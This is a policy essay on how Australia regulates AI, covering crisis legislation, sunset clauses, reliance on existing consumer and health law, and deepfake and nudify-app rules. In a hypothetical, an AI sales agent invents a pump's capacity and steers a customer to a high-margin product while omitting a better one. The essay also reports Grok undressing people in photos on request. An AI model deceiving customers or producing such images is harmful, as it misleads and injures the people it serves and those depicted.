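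Advocates of early regulation often rely on the second half of the dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control over time. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post that criticises such calls, quotes the writer John Frank Weaver urging governments in 2014 to regulate AI "early and often". People who would rather wait can equally cite the first half, that more is known about a technology later on. Both groups are using only part of the argument. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how quickly governments gain knowledge and how quickly they lose control.

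Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct later, and wanted societies to keep the ability to control a technology even after it was in wide use. For AI, this suggests treating models differently depending on how they are released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if something goes wrong. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and the company can't recall it. So, other things being equal, the case for testing before release is stronger for models whose weights will be published.

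A government also doesn't necessarily learn just by waiting. If companies don't have to report incidents or test results, officials may find out little for years. Reporting duties have costs, but they produce information and leave companies fairly free in how they design their products. A government that doesn't yet know which precautions to require could reasonably start with reporting duties.

Some philosophers think Collingridge overstated the problem. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* contends that it is not a true dilemma. It is at least a matter of degree, and there may be a period when officials know enough to write a useful rule and companies can still comply cheaply. Whether AI has reached or passed that point probably varies by use.

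### Laws passed after a crisis

Statutes can become hard to change too, which is one reason the law professor Roberta Romano objects to legislating in a crisis. Her 2014 article on American financial law, *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, describes how voters and the media press politicians to act before anyone has worked out what went wrong. In her account, Congress has no time to design a remedy, so it takes proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for a different problem. The new law is likely to miss the cause of the crisis, and America's checks and balances then make it hard to repeal. Romano calls this pattern an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*.

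Her first example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at several large companies. The act made outside auditors vouch for companies' internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts accurate. Congress took the idea from a 1991 banking law and, according to Romano, didn't analyse whether it would suit public companies of every size. Congress exempted the smallest ones eight years later.

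Romano is harsher about the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the response to the global financial crisis. It is 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the main banking act of 1933, and it required regulators to write about 400 rules. By its first anniversary, they had missed 104 deadlines. She suspects that legislators delegate so much partly to avoid blame, since they can fault the regulator if a rule fails and take credit if it succeeds. The act also did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that she places at the centre of the crisis.

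Her third example, the Basel II international agreement on how much capital banks should hold, fits the argument less neatly. Central bankers and supervisors began work on it in 1998 and approved it in 2004, with far more expertise than Congress and no crisis to hurry them. Romano blames the Basel rules for encouraging banks around the world to buy large amounts of the mortgage assets that later collapsed. If that is right, haste can't be the main problem. She argues that financial firms keep changing what they do, partly in response to the rules, so even well-informed rules go out of date. AI companies also change quickly, so a law that officials drafted calmly over several years would still need regular revision.

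Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that financial reform tends to pass only after a crash because investors are numerous and poorly organised, while the financial industry is cohesive and well funded. In normal times the industry usually gets its way, but a crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the investors. On this view, a country that refused to legislate after a crisis would often not legislate at all.

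John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, worries more about what follows. Once the public loses interest, regulators write weak rules and enforce them timidly, and eventually legislators cut the law back. He calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down the whole financial system, do especially badly. Even unions and pension funds may side with the banks, because such rules can reduce lending and employment. Taub (2015) made a similar complaint in *Regulating in the Light*, noting that the top American banks were larger than before the 2008 crisis, more than six years after it began. She proposed public hearings after a crisis to make use of politicians' energy for reform.

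Romano replies that investors do have organised advocates. Unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies lobby for them in ordinary times too, and businesses often disagree with one another. She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself by expecting regulators both to correct a law's flaws and to give in to business. But both could happen, because pressure from business could remove a law's expensive mistakes along with its useful parts.

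The historical evidence is too thin to settle this. Trebbi (2024), commenting on research that tested the Iron Law, pointed out that it drew on three banking crises between 1915 and 2016, a period with twelve financial crises of various kinds. He also doubted that a statute's text shows how strict it is. Romano's page counts have the same weakness, since a long act may be full of exemptions.

The AI industry resembles Coffee's picture in some ways. A few rich companies build the leading models, and the people AI might harm are scattered and mostly don't know one another. Efforts to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened also have few natural supporters. Romano's objection applies better to some AI incidents than others. Investigators may need months to learn why an autonomous agent broke into a computer system, and a parliament that acts sooner is guessing at the cause. Australia's deepfake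 law, by contrast, responded to a harm whose cause was clear from the start.

Her argument also relies on American institutions. An Australian government usually controls the lower house and has no separately elected president to persuade, although it often needs votes from other parties in the Senate. An AI law should therefore be easier to change in Australia than in the United States, whether to fix its faults or to weaken it.

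### Sunset clauses

Romano's remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature passes it again. She suggests five or six years. By then people should understand the crisis better and have seen what the law does.

An expiry date alone isn't enough, because busy legislators may renew a law without examining it. Romano would have the original act state how to judge its success. Independent experts would review the law and recommend that Congress keep, change or repeal it, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation within a set time. She would also let regulators exempt some firms from a rule, or try different rules on different firms, so that the reviewers had something to compare.

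In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed sunset laws to review their government agencies. These reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Several states later abandoned the reviews because their part-time legislators couldn't keep up. Congress also gave an expiry date to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator it created in 1974, and has kept renewing it. Romano notes that companies went on inventing new financial products under the commission, so an expiry date doesn't necessarily deter investment.

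Coffee objected that Romano criticises Congress for legislating without evidence, then proposes sunset clauses without much evidence either. Romano admits that the research is limited and mostly qualitative. Coffee also expected the financial industry to dominate the sunset reviews. Romano answers that public hearings are harder to dominate than a regulator's technical rule-making, which few people follow.

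She may be right about the hearings, but if a law expires unless legislators act, its opponents need only delay the vote. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected sunset clauses for this reason. He preferred compulsory reviews after which a programme would continue unless Congress voted to change it. Romano thinks limits on debate could solve the problem. Most of Australia's delegated rules already expire after about ten years unless the government remakes them, but its statutes generally have no end date.

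Reviewing a preventive AI law would be difficult under either arrangement. If five years passed without a disaster, supporters could say the law had worked and opponents could say it had never been needed. To tell which side was right, reviewers would need records of near misses and of dangerous flaws that companies found before release, so the law would have to require those records from the start.

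### What the theory leaves to evidence

It is unclear how often people harmed by AI can identify the company responsible and win compensation. Australia has had almost no test cases, which could mean that AI does little harm that people can sue over, or that victims don't know what happened to them. These explanations call for opposite policies. Complaints to regulators and surveys of people affected by automated decisions would help show which is right.

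A developer's ability to pay is easier to investigate. Analysts can compare its assets and insurance with the damage from past software failures, though these may be a poor guide to what future models could do.

It would also help to know whether developers or outside testers find dangerous flaws first. If developers usually find and fix them first, detailed rules will add cost but little safety. The case for compulsory testing is much stronger if outsiders often find serious problems that developers have missed. Even then, a test is worth requiring only if the company must act on a bad result and the benefit exceeds the cost of testing all the models, including the harmless ones.

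Romano and Coffee disagree about what happens to a law after it passes, and countries that already have AI laws can provide some evidence. Counting the amendments isn't enough, because a government that relaxes a testing duty may have learned that the tests were useless, or it may have given in to the companies that had to run them. To find out which, researchers would have to look at what the tests had found.

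## The case for existing law, amended gap by gap

Australia's consumer, privacy and medicines laws applied to AI before anyone proposed an AI act, and many people think the country should keep relying mainly on them. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Laws that don't mention AI already cover most of the harm it does.
2. Reviews can find the remaining gaps, and Parliament can close them one at a time.
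3. A general AI act would cost investment and productivity.
4. Waiting for the reviews before deciding on such an act does little damage.

### Who makes the argument

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of an inquiry the Treasurer ordered into raising productivity, makes the case in the most detail. In its interim report that August, the commission asked the government to look for gaps in current rules and to pause work on the mandatory guardrails, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. By the time the commission finished in December, the government had dropped the guardrails. The commission welcomed this and said the government should make AI-specific laws only if existing legal frameworks cannot be adapted well enough to deal with the harm and technology-neutral rules would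 be unworkable or too weak.

The commission therefore accepts some technology-specific law. It gives the example of cars, which must meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import them. The government decided that technology-neutral laws wouldn't protect people well enough from badly designed vehicles.

The Productivity Commission had three objections to the guardrails. The guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses even where another law already dealt with the risk. They might have treated common chatbots such as ChatGPT as high-risk whatever people used them for. And they regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so "do not directly prevent harm". The last objection is unconvincing because it would apply equally to brake tests, which don't directly prevent crashes but let manufacturers find and fix faulty brakes before selling cars.

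Tim Ayres, the industry minister, put more weight on regulators' expertise in their own sectors. The National AI Plan, from his Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also argued that Australia can't gain much from AI unless people trust it, so Ayres was not presenting safety as an obstacle to growth. Businesses had told the government they were unsure who would be liable if AI went wrong. The plan's answer was to explain how existing consumer, workplace and product liability laws apply.

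The Coalition agreed with Labor that Australia didn't need an AI act. Business groups including the Business Council of Australia and the Tech Council told the Productivity Commission that mandatory rules should wait until the reviews were complete. Individual submissions varied more. The Australian Information Industry Association said unfinished legislation was delaying investment, but it could accept new laws for high-risk uses. MYOB, which makes accounting software, mostly wanted to know what was happening with the guardrails and who in the supply chain would be responsible. Montu, a health company, feared overregulation but said a lack of clear rules "creates risks of its own".

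Larger organisations, including Microsoft and Telstra, said they already followed practices similar to the guardrails. If so, making the guardrails compulsory would have cost these companies little and made little difference to what they did. Smaller firms without such practices would have borne most of the cost and accounted for most of any improvement in safety.

### How much existing law covers

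An employer that discriminates against job applicants breaks the law whether a manager or a computer program rejects them. The Productivity Commission prefers this kind of law because it stays relevant as technology changes and gives nobody a reason to switch tools to escape a rule. Similarly, work safety law requires employers to protect workers as far as is reasonably practicable. That duty covers a rostering program that gives people dangerously long shifts, even before anyone gets hurt.

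The government funded reviews to check how well such laws work for AI. Three came out in 2025: Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, the Department of Health's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, and the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. All three were broadly reassuring about the wording of the law.

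| Review | Overall finding | Problems it identified | Matters outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, on consumer law | "Generally well adapted" to AI | Whether an AI product is a good or a service; who counts as its manufacturer | Consumer rights specific to software; a full review of the burden of proof |
| Department of Health, on Medicare, aged care and health records | Minor and technical amendments needed | Some secrecy offences apply only if a person discloses or receives the information | Medical devices; consumer law |
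| TGA, on medical devices | "Largely appropriate" | Unapproved products in use; unclear responsibility for AI's output | Products that are not therapeutic goods |

A law can cover a product without anyone enforcing it. Many doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Developers say the scribes are not medical devices because they only summarise. But users told the TGA that scribes often propose diagnoses or treatments that the doctor never mentioned. A scribe that does this is a medical device and needs approval before sale, so the TGA concluded that some were "potentially being supplied in breach of the Act".

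Enforcement is difficult. Some software runs on overseas servers, where the TGA may have no jurisdiction. Some developers expect doctors to check a product's output but refuse to say much about the data behind it. The TGA also found that doctors often check less carefully after a short trial.

Supporters of existing law can fairly reply that an AI act would need enforcement too. If AI scribes are already illegal without approval, a second law against them would add little, and the money might be better spent on inspectors. The TGA planned compliance action and better guidance for software companies.

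That reply is less convincing for products that no regulator has to approve. The Department of Health noted that the Privacy Act sets no minimum testing standards for AI models. It found that people harmed by AI in health care can seek redress, but that harm is hard to detect and the law is hard to enforce. It concluded that this supported more checks before and after products reach the market. It suggested that economy-wide guardrails could extend such checks to AI scribes and wearable health products outside the TGA's rules. The department wanted only small changes to its own statutes, but it also saw a use for the preventive duties that the government later dropped.

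### A customer misled by an AI agent

Consumer law is probably the strongest part of the existing system, so it makes a good test. Suppose a hardware chain has an AI sales agent on its website. A customer tells it that her garage floods in heavy rain. The agent recommends an A$600 pump and assures her it will cope, but the pump is far too weak. In the next storm, water ruins A$15,000 worth of her belongings.

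The customer should get her A$600 back. She told the retailer what the pump was for, so the law guarantees that it is fit for that purpose. Treasury explains that a customer like her has to show that the product failed but doesn't have to work out why. The retailer has also broken the ban on misleading conduct, even if it acted honestly and didn't know the agent would invent a pump's capacity. Some businesses told Treasury that liability without fault might put small firms off using AI. Treasury saw no reason to change the rule, since a business is responsible for choosing tools that work.

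The retailer may be able to recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier, because consumer guarantees also protect businesses on most purchases under A$100,000. Treasury gives the example of a company that pays A$1,000 a month for a ready-made chatbot and can claim against the supplier if a malfunction misleads its customers. Although the law does not mention AI, it gives both the retailer and the supplier a reason to prevent mistakes.

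Consumers who have a right to a refund don't always get one. In a 2023 survey that Treasury cites, 31% of consumers who had recently had a problem and taken action were still waiting for a resolution. Only 23% had settled the matter directly with the business.

The A$15,000 is harder to recover, because the customer must prove that the bad advice caused her loss. The retailer might argue that the storm would have overwhelmed any pump, or that she installed hers badly, but it could argue the same if a human salesman had advised her. Comparing a transcript of the agent's advice with the pump's specifications would show that the advice was wrong, without anyone having to look inside the model.

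Now suppose the agent said nothing false but steered her towards the pump with the highest profit margin and didn't mention a better one. Silence can be misleading if a customer could reasonably expect to be told the missing fact. But she might have to find out how the agent ranks products to prove she was misled. The retailer might not know, and the supplier might call it a trade secret. The Automated Decision-Making and Society research centre was describing this sort of problem when it told the Productivity Commission that opaque AI systems make existing laws "extremely difficult" to apply.

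A regulator has a better chance than she does. In 2022 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) won penalties against the hotel comparison site Trivago, whose algorithm had favoured booking sites that paid it more. But the ACCC can't pursue every dispute over a pump, and a case like Trivago's takes years.

Treasury considered whether courts should sometimes presume that a faulty AI system caused a customer's loss, as the European Commission had proposed in a directive it has since withdrawn. Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed this, and defended the long-standing principle that people who sue must prove their case. That is a reasonable objection to reversing the burden of proof, but a weaker one to making retailers record how their AI agents rank products and hand over those records in a dispute.

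The law is least settled when the customer uses her own AI agent. Suppose she asks an agent made by an overseas company to choose and buy a pump. Because the retailer has told her nothing, she would probably have to claim against the agent's maker. If the agent is a service, its maker owes her reasonable care and skill but isn't liable under the rules on safety defects, which cover only goods. Treasury heard no evidence that the current rules for attributing conduct to companies were unsuitable, but accepted that they might need to be reconsidered for autonomous agents.

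Consumer law doesn't require a developer to test an AI model before release, even if a hundred retailers rely on it. The consumer affairs minister can require tests before a consumer good goes on sale. But for services, this power covers only work such as installing or repairing those goods, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot sold by subscription.

Parliament could extend that power to digital services. This would be an advance duty in a technology-neutral law, the kind of reform the gap-by-gap approach recommends. Some people asked Treasury to recommend a broader power, but it considered the question outside its review. Most of those it consulted opposed mandatory safety standards for AI products at the time.

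### Finding and closing the gaps

The Productivity Commission sorts legal gaps into four types. AI may create a new harm or make a rare one common, as it did with sexual deepfakes. A law's wording may leave it unclear whether the law applies to AI. AI may make an existing offence, such as fraud, much easier to commit. AI may also make it hard to tell who is liable.

Reviews of individual laws are good at finding unclear wording. The Department of Health, for example, realised that someone might get around a ban on disclosing information to "a person" by giving it to an AI model. Parliament can fix that by changing a few words. If fraud increases, more police or higher penalties may be needed, and those don't require an AI act either.

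Liability is harder to review one law at a time, because a developer, a software firm and a retailer may have obligations under several laws. Treasury left discrimination largely to discrimination law, and the Department of Health left consumer protection to Treasury. This division was sensible, but it meant each department could approve the laws it reviewed without anybody checking whether any law required the developer to test its model.

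The reviews also began when the guardrails were still government policy. The Department of Health designed its review to complement them, and Treasury expected the government's wider work on AI safety to consider remedies under other laws. The findings that existing laws needed only small changes therefore did not show that small changes would be enough for AI as a whole, and someone needed to reconsider that question once the government had dropped the guardrails.

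The Productivity Commission wanted agencies to work with the AI Safety Institute on their reviews. The institute could help with risks that no single regulator covers, but it can't make a minister introduce a bill.

Privacy law shows how slow reform can be. In September 2023, the government responded to a review of the Privacy Act, and Parliament passed a first set of changes in late 2024. The government had agreed only in principle to many other proposals, including giving people more control over their own data. In August 2025, the National Law Review's *Australian Privacy Law* asked whether the reforms were on pause. In December, the plan said only that the Attorney-General was leading work on a modernised act.

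By then the Productivity Commission instead recommended replacing the current privacy principles, which it thought encouraged box-ticking, with a general duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. This may be a good idea, but a law whose principles the commission wants to replace is an uncertain basis for regulating AI in the meantime.

Defenders of the gap-by-gap approach can point out that governments delay general acts too, and that Parliament passed the deepfake offences quickly. The privacy delays may show a lack of political will more than a fault in the method. But closing each gap takes political will, and governments can easily put other bills ahead of reforms that no scandal has made urgent. Changes to consumer law also involve the states and territories, which had yet to consider Treasury's findings with the federal government when the review was published.

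The Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, proposed a quick review of existing laws while work on the guardrails continued. The Productivity Commission replied that nobody could design the guardrails properly without first knowing where the gaps were. The commission recommended the TGA's review as a template, yet that review had included a comparison of the TGA's own rules with the proposed guardrails. This suggests that agencies could have reviewed existing laws and worked on the guardrails at the same time, though a final law would still have had to wait for their results.

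### What a general act would cost

The Productivity Commission cites research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to show that regulation can discourage innovation. After the law took effect, investment in European technology start-ups fell by 24% relative to the United States. Another study found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market.

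The commission acknowledges that most of this evidence is short-term and firms may have adapted since. Some of the effects may also reflect changes in market concentration. But the law affected American firms too, so comparisons with the United States may understate the harm it did.

The GDPR is an odd example to use against AI-specific law, because it is technology-neutral and regulates personal data whether or not a company uses AI. The research suggests that broad and demanding rules can be expensive, which would also be true of a broad technology-neutral duty. The studies the commission cites measure costs to business, so they don't show whether better privacy was worth the price.

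The number that comes up most in this debate is A$116 billion, the amount by which the Productivity Commission thinks AI could raise Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) over a decade. The commission started from a cautious estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and changed some of his assumptions:

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
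| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 70% |
| Share of all tasks where firms adopt AI | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain on each of those tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The last row shows the gain in multifactor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, and is the product of the two rows above it. The commission then divided the 2.3% gain by labour's share of national income, 53%, to get a rise of 4.3% in output per worker. On a year's GDP of A$2.67 trillion, that is about A$116 billion, or A$4,400 per person.

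Most of the difference from Acemoglu comes from the assumption that using AI will be profitable for 70% of the affected tasks. The commission reasoned that computing is getting cheaper and that many firms can buy ready-made AI instead of building their own. It also assumed that half of AI's uses would save capital as well as labour. With a productivity gain of only 0.5%, the estimate would be A$26 billion. But other studies predict much larger gains than the commission does, and much of the evidence on individual tasks comes from older AI models.

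The A$116 billion figure estimates what AI might be worth to Australia. The calculation does not include regulation, so it doesn't show what Australia would lose by passing an AI act. The Productivity Commission says it has "not been able to directly estimate" the effects of AI reforms, and offers the figure as a benchmark for what is at stake.

To estimate that loss, the commission would have needed to know how far an act would reduce the use of AI. If the guardrails had cut the share of tasks where AI is profitable from 70% to 63%, the loss would be about A$11.6 billion by the same arithmetic. If they had cut it to 69%, the loss would be about A$1.7 billion. Both cases are invented, and nobody has shown which is closer to the truth. Adoption could even rise if rules made customers trust AI more. Any harm that an act prevented would also have to count in its favour.

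The Productivity Commission makes a better argument, that a new act would create uncertainty. The act would contain untested terms and might overlap with other laws, so companies could delay investment until courts had interpreted it. But old laws can be unclear too. Treasury called the question of whether software is a good or a service a "barrier" to applying consumer law to new technologies. In a case about Valve, which runs an online game store, the court had to examine the parts of a digital product one by one to settle that question.

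Australian businesses seem to be adopting AI more slowly than those overseas, even though Australia has no AI act. The commission suggests that low business investment in general may be part of the reason, and doesn't claim to know how much government policy matters.

### What waiting costs

Australia imports most of its AI, and its own AI companies want to sell abroad, so the Productivity Commission thinks the country should generally follow international rules. In December 2025 there was no common approach. By the commission's count, countries and American states with broad AI laws produced 35% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while those with no AI-specific law in force produced 49%. A country that waits can see which rules work elsewhere and avoid imposing unusual requirements on its own companies.

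The commission called the reviews urgent and wanted agencies that hadn't started to begin immediately. Critics objected to delaying the guardrails until the reviews were finished. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argued that the delay could expose people and institutions to significant harm.

Harm is more serious when no one can put it right later. A retailer can refund a customer for a pump months after the sale, but if an AI scribe adds a false diagnosis to a patient's notes, other doctors may rely on it for years. People consulted by the Department of Health warned of lasting errors in health records. Doctors were already using scribes widely when the TGA studied them, and it recommended, among other things, a further review of whether they were medical devices. The TGA also put off changing the rules for software that predicts how an illness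 will develop. Such software can influence whether a patient gets treatment, but it needs no independent assessment before sale.

The Productivity Commission told the government to monitor three copyright issues for three years, including artists' incomes and the market for licensing web content, and to consider an independent review if they remained unresolved. It set no deadline for AI safety and named no warning signs that would show the government had waited too long, so ministers had to judge that themselves. They announced mandatory standards seven months after publishing the National AI Plan.

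## Incident-driven law in practice: deepfakes and nudify apps

Sexual deepfakes are a good test of the gap-by-gap approach because Australia has responded to them with several separate laws and industry rules since 2024. A sexual deepfake is a fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. "Nudify" apps make one from a photo of a clothed person. People have used these apps to make explicit images of students at Australian schools.

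### The "whack-a-mole" criticism

Whether a law is incident-driven depends on why the parliament acted, not on when the law takes effect. If a regulator finishes a rule in September, a scandal breaks in January and the rule takes effect in March, the scandal didn't cause the rule.

In December 2025, two weeks after the National AI Plan came out, Russ-Smith and colleagues made their whack-a-mole comparison in The Conversation, where academics write for the public. In their version the moles are technology companies, which find loopholes or move to countries with weaker laws. Google and OpenAI, for example, say that American "fair use" rules let them copy data from the web, and Meta and TikTok rely on an American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. An Australian AI act couldn't change either law. The article proposed aligning Australia's plan with the EU's AI Act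 and with New Zealand's Māori AI Governance Framework, which sets out principles for Indigenous control of data.

Another version of the criticism is that parliaments pass a law against one harm and then face the next. Digital Rights Watch came close to this in its *Media Release* (2025), which accused the government of lacking the desire to regulate AI systems "before they harm people" and gave nudify tools as one example. The group's complaint is easier to test because the dates of the harms and the laws are known.

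### Punishing people who share deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes became widely known in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. In August 2024, Australia's federal parliament made it a crime to share such material without consent, and the offence took effect in September. The maximum penalty is six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made the material.

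Parliament dealt with the bill in about three months. JWS's *Australian AI regulation a work in progress*, a law firm's briefing, took the debate of 25 June as a sign of a trend towards more AI regulation. The law was very late, but no single scandal prompted it. The bill was already before Parliament in June when police began investigating fake nude images of about 50 girls at a school in Victoria.

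The 2024 federal act places the duty on the user. The student magazine Grapeshot notes that the act concentrates on sharing without consent, so someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it doesn't commit the federal offence, though some states have since made it a crime to create one. A company doesn't commit the offence merely because its app made the image. Fake sexual images of children were already illegal to make or possess.

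Kate Chaney, an independent MP, tried to go further in July 2025. Her bill would have made it illegal to download tools for creating sexual deepfakes, with penalties of up to 15 years in prison, according to The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban*. The ban would have covered people who had not yet shared a deepfake, but it still put the duty on users.

Australia's best-known penalty for sexual deepfakes came under an older law, the Online Safety Act. *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*, from the eSafety Commissioner's office (eSafety), reports that in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 plus costs for posting deepfakes of several high-profile Australian women. eSafety had sued him in October 2023. The Act's technology-neutral rules on intimate images cover both real and synthetic ones, so they worked here without any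 amendment for AI. But the case took nearly two years, and the penalty couldn't undo the harm to the women.

Removing images helps victims more directly. eSafety says it got more than 85% of image-based abuse material taken down in the 2024–25 financial year. That figure covers real images as well as deepfakes, and it can't include material that nobody found or reported. People may also have saved copies before an image came down.

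### Putting duties on the services that make them

Nudify software reached a wide audience in June 2019 with an app called DeepNude, which its maker withdrew within days. eSafety warned in its submission, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, that by late 2024 such services had "proliferated online" and were easy to find.

By then eSafety had written a rule that could be used against some of them. The Commissioner had rejected an industry draft code for a broad class of websites and apps, and in June 2024 registered a binding standard instead, which took effect that December. It requires certain high-risk generative AI services to prevent people from using them to make child sexual abuse material or material that promotes terrorism. The services must regularly review and test their models and promptly fix problems. A separate code for search engines, in force since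 March 2024, requires them to keep child sexual abuse material out of the results their AI features return.

These duties apply in advance, so Australia had a testing duty for some AI services three months after the government proposed the guardrails, and it kept that duty when it dropped them. The rules are piecemeal, covering one sector and a few kinds of content, but they are not purely reactive. Anika Wells, the communications minister, overlooked this when she called the existing arrangements a "reactive system" (Information Age, *Govt ramps up big tech duty of care reforms*).

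The standard required nudify services to prevent fake images of children. Its main weakness was that its AI duties did not cover fake nudes of women made without their consent.

eSafety first used the standard against a nudify provider in September 2025, about nine months after it took effect. It warned a UK company whose sites received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. In late November the company blocked Australians from three services, according to Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025). The services later returned under a new owner, with age checks.

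More codes took effect in March 2026, requiring AI services that can produce sexually explicit material to check that users are adults. In May eSafety gave another provider, whose service was getting 50,000 Australian visits a month, 14 days to comply. The company had not responded to earlier contact. Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator targets AI-nudify platform over child safety and deepfake risks* says it is based in Argentina. By late June its service and two associated ones had cut off access for Australians, and another company that received an order that month had promised to comply.

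eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* reports that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had all either left Australia or taken steps to comply. Australians had previously visited them hundreds of thousands of times a month. eSafety achieved this with warnings and orders, backed by possible penalties of up to A$49.5 million, without taking any of the seven to court.

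That is an impressive result against overseas companies, but it is unclear how many fewer deepfakes people made. eSafety doesn't name the services, to avoid advertising them, so outsiders can't easily check whether Australians still reach them. Users may also have moved to less popular sites. More importantly, a service can comply with the March codes by checking ages. That makes it harder for a schoolboy to use the service on his classmates, but an adult can pass the check and do the same to a colleague.

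### The Grok scandal

Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photos on request. Elon Musk owned both X and Grok's developer, xAI. Users could ask for an edit in a public reply, and Grok would post the result publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned Grok, and regulators in the EU and UK began investigating, according to *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI*, an article by the child protection organisation ICMEC Australia. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

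Several Australian rules already applied to parts of this. eSafety could order X to remove an intimate image. Its codes and standards required online services to take steps against child sexual abuse material. The 2024 offence covered users who shared deepfakes, although prosecutors might have had trouble applying it to images posted by Grok's own account.

No enforceable rule clearly required xAI or X to prevent sexual deepfakes of adults. But under the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, as amended in May 2024, services are expected to build safety into their generative AI features and minimise harmful uses. eSafety can make companies report on what they do to meet the expectations, but it can't fine them for falling short. The expectation was about 19 months old when the scandal broke. It covered the right companies and the right kind of precaution, so its failure is a warning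 against relying on a broad duty without penalties.

ICMEC Australia linked the scandal to the codes due in March, which it saw as a clear message that AI systems must anticipate misuse. eSafety had registered those codes in September 2025, before the scandal, so the two-month gap does not show how quickly Australia responded to Grok. The codes also focus on keeping children away from explicit material, but most of Grok's publicised victims were women.

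The Conversation's *Sexualised deepfakes on X are a sign of things to come* (2026), an article about New Zealand's laws, argues that punishing deepfakes won't solve the problem on its own and that companies should have to assess risks and prevent predictable misuse. It also credits UK legislative action with influencing Musk. Political pressure after the fact can evidently change a product within weeks, at least when the company is famous and many governments are angry at once, but a small nudify site attracts much less attention.

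### Restricting the apps themselves

In September 2025, the government promised to ban nudify tools. Wells conceded at a press conference that Australian laws had "not kept up with the pace of technology" (Department of Infrastructure, *Doorstop Canberra*). School cases and campaigners had pushed the issue up the agenda, so this promise fits the definition of incident-driven law better than the 2024 offence does.

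The power to act on nudify apps came about 15 months later. The government included it in the digital duty of care bill, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026 after a deal with the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The duty starts in about a year, but the power over nudify apps had taken effect by early December.

The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a September draft, shows how the government meant the power to work. eSafety would first need reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website was designed or used mainly to make fake nudes. It could then order an app store or search engine to remove the app, links to it or advertising for it, normally within 24 hours. The company could ask a tribunal to review the order.

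This has a practical advantage over pursuing the apps' makers, because Apple and Google are easier to find than an anonymous developer, and a developer who renames an app still needs customers to find it. Before this, eSafety could seek to have a service delisted from search engines if its provider had ignored an order. Under the draft, the provider need not have ignored an order, and a service can't avoid the rule by checking ages. The power in force covers removal and blocking notices, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

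But the word "mainly" leaves a large gap. Grok writes text, answers questions and makes many kinds of images, so it would almost certainly fall outside the test even if it produced more fake nudes than every nudify app combined. A developer could also try to escape the test by adding ordinary photo-editing features. eSafety could still look at how people use the app, but it would probably need the developer's own records to prove what the main use is.

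App stores also can't do much about software that people run on their own computers. Nicola Henry, a researcher at RMIT University, pointed out in an article republished by Child Mags that people can adapt open-source AI models into new nudify tools. Advertising is a better target. Meta sued the company behind the nudify service CrushAI after the company ran more than 87,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in breach of Meta's rules.

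### How long the responses took

The table counts from the first widely publicised case anywhere in the world to the date each response took effect.

| Response | Harm publicly known | Response took effect | Delay | Who has to act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence of sharing sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | September 2024 | 6 years 9 months | Users | Making images without sharing them; the tools |
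| Standard for high-risk AI services | June 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years 6 months | The app or website | Fake nudes of adults |
| First warning to a nudify provider | June 2019 | September 2025 | 6 years 3 months | One UK company | Other providers |
| Codes requiring age checks | June 2019 | March 2026 | 6 years 9 months | AI services that can make explicit material | Adults who misuse them |
| Notices against nudify apps | June 2019 | December 2026 | 7 years 6 months | App stores, search engines and others who receive notices | General-purpose chatbots; software on users' own computers |
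| Digital duty of care, as a response to Grok | January 2026 | Due in late 2027 | About 1 year 11 months | Online platforms | Depends on how eSafety applies it |

None of these responses requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test it before supplying it to other companies. A developer has duties only if it also runs a service that the rules cover, as xAI does.

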